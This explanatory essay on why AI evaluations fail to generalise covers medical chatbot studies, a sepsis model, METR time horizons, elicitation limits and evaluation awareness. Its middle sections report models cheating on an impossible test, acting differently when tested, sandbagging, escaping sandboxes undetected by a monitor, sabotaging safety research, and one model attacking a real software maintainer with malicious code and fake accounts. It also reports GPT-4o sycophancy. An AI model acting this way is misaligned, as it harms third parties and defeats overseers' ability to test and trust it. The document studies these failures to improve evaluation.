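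Tests without human participants did not predict these problems. The researchers selected 236 questions on the same conditions from a medical exam benchmark. In several cases, a model scored above 80 percent on the questions while participants using it scored below 20 percent on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time, and their results for each scenario were unrelated to those of real people.

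The study used models from 2024 and English-speaking participants. The participants were healthy people reading a script, so they may have tried less hard than someone who was really ill. Newer models may ask better questions and give clearer advice, but a higher exam score wouldn't show that they do. The hospital's testers wrote their own prompts and, like the researchers who pasted in whole scenarios, probably included the symptoms that mattered.

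### The same software in different hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a statistical model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model, which is much simpler than a chatbot.

The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, the chance that a random patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, but in 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan found 0.63 at their hospital, where the model missed about two thirds of sepsis cases. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than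 guessing, to 0.83.

One likely reason was that the model used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so a prediction could count as correct even if it came too late to help. In 2022, Epic released a second version that addressed this and other problems and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model in four US health systems, using 227,091 patient visits. It performed better than the old version at every site. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland, compared with 0.83 to 0.86 in Epic's own tests. Outside evaluation succeeded here, because researchers found a serious weakness, the company revised the model,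 and a larger study confirmed the improvement.

The new results still varied widely between hospitals. To catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed one of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught less than 60 percent of its cases. Among patients who reached the threshold, the share who developed sepsis ranged from 13 percent at Michigan to 26 percent at Oregon Health & Science University. The model seemed to work better where more patients arrived with sepsis already developing, and less well in specialist hospitals with more complicated cases.

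Wong and colleagues also looked for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity, one trait at a time, and found no major ones except those they could link to how common sepsis was in each group. That is reassuring for the larger groups. But although the study covered more than 200,000 visits, only 198 of the 7,401 visits with sepsis were by Asian patients, including 30 at MetroHealth. Thirty cases are too few to estimate precisely how often the model catches sepsis in Asian patients there. If it caught 60 percent of them, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 42 to 78 percent.

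All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study doesn't show how it performs in a hospital that skips that step. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025.

### Tasks with a checkable answer and tasks that need judgement

A result on one kind of task may not carry over to another, even if both seem to need the same ability. METR measures AI progress with a "time horizon". It records how long people take to complete each of a set of mostly software tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time.

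METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The time horizon is still growing exponentially. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that it doubles about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

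Models did much worse on tasks that need judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Newsroom America also reports that METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two statements are hard to reconcile, but they suggest that models are improving at this work from a low starting point.

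The gap plausibly arises because tasks that are easy to score are also easy to train on. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is easiest when software can check the answer, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. Evaluators prefer such tasks for the same reason, so the tasks in a typical benchmark are a biased sample of useful work. Adding another thousand coding problems would make the score more precise without reducing this bias.

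Companies see a similar gap in their own work. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates of the length of task that models can complete 80 percent of the time. His estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. He was comparing an extrapolation with company data gathered in a different way, so the real gap could be much smaller. Even if it were a tenth as large, a manager who used the chart to decide what to delegate would overestimate what the models can do.

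The time horizon also has a construct validity problem, because the time a task takes humans is an imperfect measure of how difficult it is for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. Increasing the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

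The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual values. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. METR's finding is good evidence of fast progress on checkable tasks, but much weaker evidence that a model can do any particular week of someone's job.

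The hospital's chatbot answers some questions that software can check and others that take judgement. Software can check a drug's maximum dose against the leaflet. Deciding whether a worried patient should come in tonight takes judgement, and two good doctors may disagree. A vendor could easily write thousands of dose questions, but a high score on them would be weak evidence that the chatbot is right when it tells a patient to stay at home.

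### What does carry over

A result carries over best when testers choose cases that represent the situations in which people will use the model. Bean and colleagues recommend random sampling, or stratified sampling, which takes a set number of cases from each group. They argue that a small, well-chosen set of cases can be more informative than a large set chosen for convenience.

Testers also need to sample enough places. The sepsis study covered 227,091 visits but only four health systems. If those four were a random selection of US health systems, there would be a one in five chance that the model would perform worse at the next system than at any of them, because each of the five would be equally likely to have the worst result. Adding another million visits at the same four systems wouldn't change that. Testing at 19 randomly selected systems would reduce the chance to one in 20. The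 four systems weren't a random selection, so even the one in five estimate overstates how much we know.

A hospital can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the model where it will be used. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital check the sepsis model on its own patients. For a chatbot, a hospital could run a supervised pilot in which nurses correct the replies before patients see them. Bean, Payne and colleagues recommend testing with real users before any public release in healthcare. Such tests are slower and more expensive than a benchmark, but a few hundred real conversations would show whether patients leave out symptoms or misunderstand the advice, which the 520 prompts could not show.

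Comparisons between models often carry over better than the scores themselves. The new sepsis model's AUC varied by 10 points across the four sites, but it beat the old model at all of them. A hospital choosing between them can rely on that result more than on any single accuracy figure. But rankings can also change. In the medical advice study, when the models worked alone, Llama 3 named a relevant condition most often of the three and Command R+ least often. When participants used the models, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often, although the margins of error overlap.

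Where testers can't collect enough cases, they can still report how many they tested in each group. Suppose the hospital's pilot includes 2,000 questions from English-speaking adults and 12 from dialysis patients, and no reply is dangerous. The failure rate for the first group is probably below 0.15 percent, but for dialysis patients it could be as high as 22 percent. The hospital could then launch the chatbot for the first group and keep sending dialysis patients' questions to a nurse.

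## Why a model may do more, or act differently, than its tests show

A hospital can test a chatbot with well-chosen patients and questions and still misjudge the model behind it. The model may have abilities that the testers never brought out, or it may recognise a test and behave differently than it does with patients.

### What a failed attempt proves

Suppose the vendor wants to promise that nobody could use its chatbot to break into the hospital's record system. Its testers ask the chatbot for help with a break-in and get nothing that works. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) explains why a result like this can't support the promise.

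If the chatbot had produced a working break-in, it would have shown that it can do at least that much, which is a lower bound on its capability. The promise requires an upper bound, a level of ability that the chatbot does not exceed.

Every score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make through prompts, tools and training to bring out what a model can do. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to elicit it, and they can't tell which from the score alone. If they treat the score as an upper bound, they are assuming that nobody else could get much more out of the model. Barnett and Thiergart add that there is no principled method for telling whether elicitation is as good as it could be.

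On CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5 percent of buffer overflows, a type of memory error. When Project Naptime gave the same model a new scaffold, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. The initial result was therefore too low an estimate of the model's limit by a factor of at least 14.

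Passing a test is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than failing is that it lacks one, but testers still have to check how the model completed the task. UK AISI describes a cyber test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation infrastructure. If that had worked, the model might have received credit for solving the impossible task.

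### When a practical limit is reasonable

People often act on upper limits that they can't prove. A town doesn't know how high its river could rise, so it builds its flood wall higher than any flood on record, with a margin based on how far earlier floods exceeded the previous record. Evaluators can similarly try as hard as they can to elicit a dangerous capability, and accept the model only if its score is still far below the dangerous level.

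Barnett and Thiergart accept that strong elicitation could work in principle for judging whether people can misuse an existing model. Evaluators would have to get more out of the model than any attacker could, on every route to harm that an attacker might take, but they wouldn't have to find everything it can do. They gain an advantage by testing a version without safety training and by training the model for the dangerous task. They lose that advantage if an attacker steals the weights, the numbers that make up the model, and trains it too. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluations did not yet meet this standard, because evaluators could probably get more out of a model than amateurs could, but perhaps not more than a state's specialists.

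The Naptime result gives some idea of how large the margin should be. Suppose the vendor's testers, with every advantage, get the chatbot to complete 0.5 percent of a set of break-in tasks, and they consider 20 percent dangerous. Another 14-fold improvement would raise the score to 7 percent, which is still below that threshold. If the score had started at 5 percent, the same improvement would raise it to 70 percent, far above the threshold.

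Scores can also jump when a model gains a single missing skill. If a break-in takes four steps, a model that can do only three of them scores zero until somebody supplies the fourth or the model learns it from an explanation in the prompt. Testers who want to rely on a margin should therefore score each step separately as well as the whole task.

This defence is much weaker for a model that acts on its own against its developer's wishes. Even testers who outdo human attackers may miss a danger, since such a model might use abilities that no human found a way to elicit. It might also deliberately do badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Training the model on good solutions may bring out an ability it is holding back, but only where humans have such solutions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities",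 but lists among its limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than the company believes.

### What an evaluator is able to notice

Elicitation concerns how hard testers try to draw out what a model can do. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) instead examines what testers can tell apart, and it reaches a similar limit.

Suppose a tester who can distinguish ten shades of blue wants to know how many someone else can distinguish. The tester shows them pairs of cards and asks whether each pair matches. Someone who sees only five shades will eventually call two cards identical that look different to the tester. They can't hide this weakness, because the cards look the same to them. But someone who sees a hundred shades, and knows which ones the tester confuses, can ignore the finer differences and answer as a person who sees ten would. Passing the test therefore shows that a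 person sees at least as finely as the tester, but not how much more finely.

Mahran proves a general version. Two inputs are the same to an agent if it perceives them identically, and the agent must then treat them alike. If a model can distinguish every pair of inputs that its evaluator can, it can tell apart everything it needs to pass any test the evaluator can grade, provided every input has an acceptable reply. If the model can't distinguish two inputs that the evaluator can, an evaluator who tries both will catch it. Mahran traces the idea to his 2012 work, which concluded that a judge comparing perceptions can certify that two things are different but not that they are the same.

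So sending more prompts won't help the hospital detect differences that its two clinicians can't see. If neither knows much about kidney disease, a chatbot that gives adequate dialysis advice and one that gives expert advice will look equally good to them. A third clinician helps only by noticing something the first two miss, so a kidney specialist would add more than another general practitioner.

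The theorem concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary for a task but not enough to do it. It also assumes that the model can work out how to imitate a weaker model and then do so. A perfect imitation can't be detected from behaviour alone, but an imperfect one may leave traces. Mahran therefore rules out proof that an uncooperative model lacks an ability, but doesn't show how often real models hide one.

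### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Testers usually find it in the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned in December that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In 96 percent of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings.

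A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and neither shows that the model changed its behavior. The suspicion was also correct, since the model was being tested. This suspicion would matter most if the model rarely had it in ordinary use, because a model that suspected a test everywhere would have no reason to behave differently in one.

Anthropic has looked for cases in which a model's awareness of being tested changed its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the method. An investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36 percent,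 and Opus 5 in 32 percent. But cheema complains that Anthropic offers almost no estimate of how much the choices changed or in which direction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives an earlier figure of 29 percent for Mythos Preview, but that figure comes from a different measure, so it can't be combined with the later ones to show a trend.

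*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on whether a model behaves differently when told it is being tested. The model was given a task with a tempting shortcut, and in some runs an added line said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The line made little difference to the older Fable 5.1 (57 and 53 percent). The experiment took a couple of days and used one unusually explicit line, and peralice calls the result very tentative. If it holds up, a test that Fable 5.2 can easily recognise might show only about a fifth of its usual cheating.

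Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within months from near zero to almost the level of US models.

Testers may also find it harder in future to tell whether a model has noticed a test, because models can do more reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For earlier models, the limit was about 6 minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. If a chain of thought doesn't mention a test, that is therefore now weaker evidence that the model hasn't noticed one.

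UK AISI also asked models to try to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor checked their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. These figures exclude refusals, and Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 percent of its runs. If it refused at the same rate in that sandbox, about 16 percent of all runs there ended in an undetected escape.

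That test used a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the model had been told to escape. The test measures what Mythos 5.2 can do when instructed, but gives little evidence about whether it would try to escape in ordinary use. The monitor also caught almost every escape that needed the most complicated actions.

The hospital's supervised pilot is a good defence against both evaluation awareness and badly chosen questions. If real patients send the messages through the real system, there are few signs of a test for the model to detect. Testers of dangerous abilities rarely have this option, because they can't let a model attack a real hospital to see whether it would.

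### The July 2026 incident and its replay

In July 2026, a model attacked real people during a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), UK AISI had given Claude Mythos 5 a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

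In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. It called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the situation with simulated tools to find out whether the model had simply been mistaken. On long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its history with a summary and works from that. The researchers edited the summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 included. When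 they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers also paused the task to question the model. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it attacked anyway when it resumed the task. Of the other six models in this comparison, all but Opus 5.5 also often attacked in circumstances where they said it would cause harm. This strongly supports the earlier argument that a questionnaire is a poor guide to what an agent will do. The result depended on the question's wording, though. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models.

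Next, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
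| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

The zeros in the table are more reassuring for Opus 5.5 than for GPT-5.5. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, such as difficulty carrying out the attack, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5's reasoning was mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

But Opus 5.5 and the other recent Anthropic models also suspected far more often than Mythos 5 that they were in a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Mythos 5 considered this in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the newer models' lower attack rates to better alignment. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether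 training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement.

If the 300 clean runs of Opus 5.5 were independent, they would put its attack rate in such exercises below 1 percent. But they are three repeats of 100 scenarios, so the limit could be as high as 3 percent. The model may recognise these exercises as tests, and more runs wouldn't show whether either limit holds for exercises it doesn't recognise.

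Suspicion can also raise the rate of attacks in a test, because a model may attack a target it thinks is fake more readily than a real one. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent result may overstate what it would do on the real internet.

This excuse has limits, because models also call real things simulated. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but many human developers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that 0.76 percent of internal deployment traffic showed signs of a model thinking it was in a simulation. They recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even when the model says nothing there is real. That seems right, since the July incident shows what happens if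 the model is wrong.

The replay doesn't measure how often such attacks happen in ordinary use. It covers only cyber exercises, and much of the analysis relies on what the models wrote about themselves. UK AISI also urges caution about its separate tests of whether models sabotage safety research. In those tests, Opus 4.7 never actively continued sabotage and Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time, but evaluation awareness and the narrow range of behaviours tested make both results uncertain. METR has raised doubts about evaluation awareness in its own reviews.

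### When the trigger never appears in the tests

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how far a test can mislead a black-box evaluator, who sees only the model's outputs, if the model behaves badly only in a context that the test almost never includes. One example is a driverless car whose test data includes very little snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows all winter.

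Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice only when a patient dictates a message without punctuation. Staff typed nearly all the test prompts, so only one in 10,000 prompts produced this way would look dictated, while 30 percent of patients dictate. With 520 prompts, there is a 95 percent chance that none looks dictated, in which case this chatbot produces the same results as one that is always safe. The testers then cannot tell from the results whether the true failure rate is zero or 30 percent.

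For *m* prompts drawn independently, Srivastava proves that the average error of any estimate of the risk in use is at least

(*δL*/4) × (1 − *ε*)<sup>*m*</sup>

Here *ε* is how often the trigger appears in tests, *δ* is how often it appears in use, and *L* is how much worse the model does when the trigger is present. In the example, *L* is 1, so the average error across the two possible chatbots is at least 7 percentage points, however the testers analyse their results. They would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95 percent chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

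As with Wu and colleagues' hidden block of strings, adapting the prompts to earlier replies doesn't help if the trigger could be anywhere, though it helps a great deal if someone thinks to try dictation. The theorem is about the worst case and doesn't show that any particular model has such a trigger. Srivastava also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a model could respond to a secret signal that no tester could find in a feasible amount of time.

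Evaluation awareness fits this pattern well. If a change in behavior is triggered by a situation not looking like a test, the trigger may be almost absent from the tests and present nearly all the time in use. Making a test more realistic then helps more than making it longer.

Access to the model's internals can help. An evaluator may be able to train a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity and detects whether the trigger is active. Srivastava measures a probe's quality with a number *γ*, where 1 is perfect and values near 0 are little better than guessing. To estimate the risk to within *e*, with a chance *η* of a larger error, it is enough to have

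18 / (*γ*²*e*²) × ln(12/*η*)

samples. With a probe of quality 0.8, a margin of 5 percentage points and a 5 percent chance of error, that is about 62,000 samples. Halving the quality of the probe quadruples the number.

This requires a probe of known quality and someone who knows what it should look for. Srivastava's evaluator with internal access may also use samples from real deployment, which the black-box evaluator never gets, so some of the advantage comes from the samples. A hospital that drew 520 questions from its pilot would see about 156 dictated ones and would discover the problem without looking inside the model.

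### Whether good behaviour can rule out a hidden objective

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues without revealing it. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that no amount of behavioural testing can verify that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides an objective during every test produces the same test results as a model that never had one.

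They consider behavioural testing sufficient for showing that a capability is present, and for setting limits on bias or on failures under specified conditions, but they object to treating it as proof that deception or hidden objectives are absent. They argue that laws and other governance documents increasingly call for such evidence, although a company can often satisfy the letter of the law with paperwork. This part of the argument is less secure because they checked only 4 of the 21 documents in their inventory against the original legal text.

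Tests can provide evidence that a model has no hidden objective, even though they cannot prove it. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden objective, and testing would expose half of those models. A clean result then lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 10 percent to about 5 percent. If testing would expose none of them, the chance stays at 10 percent. The value of a clean result therefore depends on how often testing exposes the models that have hidden objectives, and nobody knows that rate for the most capable models.

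To study this, researchers can give a model a hidden objective and ask other teams to find it. Seth and Sankarapu cite one such blind exercise, in which teams with interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal computations, clearly outperformed a team that had neither the tools nor access to the data. The tools may therefore not explain the whole difference.

They also cite probes that caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. If deception were rare, false alarms could still far outnumber correct detections. In a million responses, 100 of them deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 of the deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest ones. People could use the probe to choose which responses to examine, but they would need other evidence to decide which ones are deceptive.

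A probe also can't prove that an objective is absent. Mahran's argument applies here too, since a probe that responds identically to two internal states can't distinguish between them. Seth and Sankarapu take seriously the objection that they would replace one weak form of assurance with another, so they propose combining probes with experiments that disable parts of the model and comparisons of the model before and after safety training. They want governments to ask for narrower claims if independent teams can't reproduce such evidence. They say they would substantially revise their view if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release from behaviour alone.

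Developers can also limit the damage a misaligned model could do, an approach known as AI control. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as a complement to their proposal because it addresses a different question. AI control may be more useful for the hospital, because a chatbot with no access to the prescription system can't change a patient's prescription there, whatever its objectives are.

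## Why an evaluation does not cover future conditions

After a test, the model can change, and so can the system built around it, the people who use or attack it, and the world it gives advice about. For example, the vendor could connect the chatbot to the prescription system next month, and the hospital's test would not cover the new arrangement. The 520 replies in that test came from version 2.1 in March 2026, with one set of patient leaflets. The statement about those replies will always be true, but it becomes a poorer guide to the chatbot as time passes. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that evaluation scores expire and should be labelled with an expiry date.

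### The model changes

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. The new version was sycophantic: it flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The model's name had not changed, so sound test results for GPT-4o from March applied to a version that most users no longer had.

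OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the automated tests of behaviour generally looked good, as did an A/B test of how much a small number of users liked the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, and no test in the release process measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the good test results, and later called this the wrong decision.

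The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model in training for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A hospital vendor could make the same mistake by testing a new model with the old leaflets, and new leaflets with the old model, but never the new model with the new leaflets. OpenAI also expected the update to be fairly subtle and did not announce it prominently, so customers had little reason to rerun their own tests.

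Most updates weaken older evidence much less. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which discusses trials of an AI tutor in school science, notes that the underlying model may change quickly while features such as practice questions and feedback stay much the same. A school can still learn something about the new version from a trial of the old one. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) adds that findings about people and institutions may last longer than findings about models, and that nobody can tell from a result's age alone how outdated it is.

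### The system around the model changes

The same model can do more, without retraining, when people give it more time, better tools or better instructions. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than most published tests allow. The models could submit up to 999 answers to a task, and in half of the runs they learned whether each answer was right.

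| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | New limit | Average gain, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

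The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The scoring was also generous, because a model got credit for its best answer even if it later replaced that answer with a worse one. The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the usual limits were already high. On HealthBench, by contrast, even a budget 600 times as large made almost no difference. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A chatbot answering a patient usually can't do that, so the hospital has less to fear from this change than a bank worried about hackers.

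A larger token budget greatly improves performance on hacking tasks. For one recent model, UK AISI's estimate of the 80 percent time horizon rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. Tokens are also getting cheaper, so the same money will buy an attacker a longer attempt. A result obtained with a small budget can therefore go out of date even if nobody changes the model.

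Studies vary in how much they find the scaffold affects a model's results. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, compared three scaffolds on a benchmark of general office-style tasks, using five models. The largest gap was 28 percentage points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, but it falls to 14 points if runs affected by a software fault are counted as failures instead of excluded. One scaffold also had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference. The gap for GPT-5.5 was at most 6 points. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that two models did not perform significantly better with scaffolds their own developers had optimised for them than with METR's general-purpose ones. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found differences of 0 to 8 points in the share of tasks solved, but up to a fortyfold difference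 in tokens used per solved task.

New features can also make a system worse or fail to work as intended. OpenAI saw some cases where ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations added to the sycophancy, but had no evidence that this was widespread. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) describes how vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools looked up real documents. Researchers later tested the tools and found hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries. The hospital's vendor could make the same claim about its leaflet library, and would need a similar test to check it.

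### Users and attackers change

In the weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the company, the US government, UK AISI and private firms spent thousands of hours looking for jailbreaks, which are ways to get past a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of hacking abilities. On 12 June, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

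The order did not give details, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. The company reviewed a demonstration of the method, which found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and reported that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. If that account is right, the method was narrow and its discovery is consistent with the test results, although it shows that someone could get past Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had not claimed that the safeguards were impossible to bypass, and said it suspected that no model could yet resist every jailbreak.

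Once a model is public, its users also greatly outnumber its testers. If 100,000 users each spend six minutes trying to get around a safeguard, they spend 10,000 hours in total. Only one has to succeed and post the method online for people with no skill to copy it. A failure rate measured before the method is posted is a poor estimate of the rate afterward.

Developers can make attacks harder. In December 2025, UK AISI found that it could bypass the safeguards of every system it tested, but that a universal jailbreak now took several hours to find instead of minutes (UKTN, *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds*, 2025). "Experts needed several hours, using the methods they knew in December" is a more useful result than "resists jailbreaks", because a reader can see how it might go out of date.

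Ordinary users also change what they ask. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI wrote that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier. Sycophancy matters more to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone fixing a spreadsheet. The hospital's patients may likewise ask the chatbot about side effects at first, and about chest pain once they trust it.

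### The world changes

Suppose a regulator halves the maximum dose of a painkiller in June. The chatbot's reply, which two clinicians approved in March, is now dangerous, even though the model, the system and the patient have not changed. A new law can have the same effect, for instance by requiring a pharmacist to confirm certain advice.

The Fable 5 order is a different kind of example. It took effect as soon as Anthropic received it. Customers regained access to the model on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the controls, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A company that relied on Fable 5 could have had excellent test results and still been without a working product for more than two weeks.

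Dependence also changes how much harm a given failure rate does. Suppose the chatbot gives 100 dangerous replies a year. In the first year, nine patients in ten check with a nurse before acting, so 10 act on bad advice. By the third year, the hospital has cut its nurse phone line and only four in ten check, so 60 act on bad advice. The chatbot would score the same in both years. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) argues that for reasons like these, confidence in an old decision decays unless someone renews it, and that the speed varies by system. The paper offers a way to think about this decay but no measured rates.

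### Forecasting the next model

Evaluators can test only models that exist, so any claim about the next model is a forecast, and they need some reason to expect it to resemble the last. METR, for example, concluded from its tests of GPT-5 that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create certain severe risks, such as a model automating AI research. When METR later examined GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes (with a range from 75 to 350 minutes), in line with the trend, and again judged the risk low. The forecast held, but it covered only incremental changes, so METR had to check that OpenAI had made no critical change to the model's design or training before applying it.

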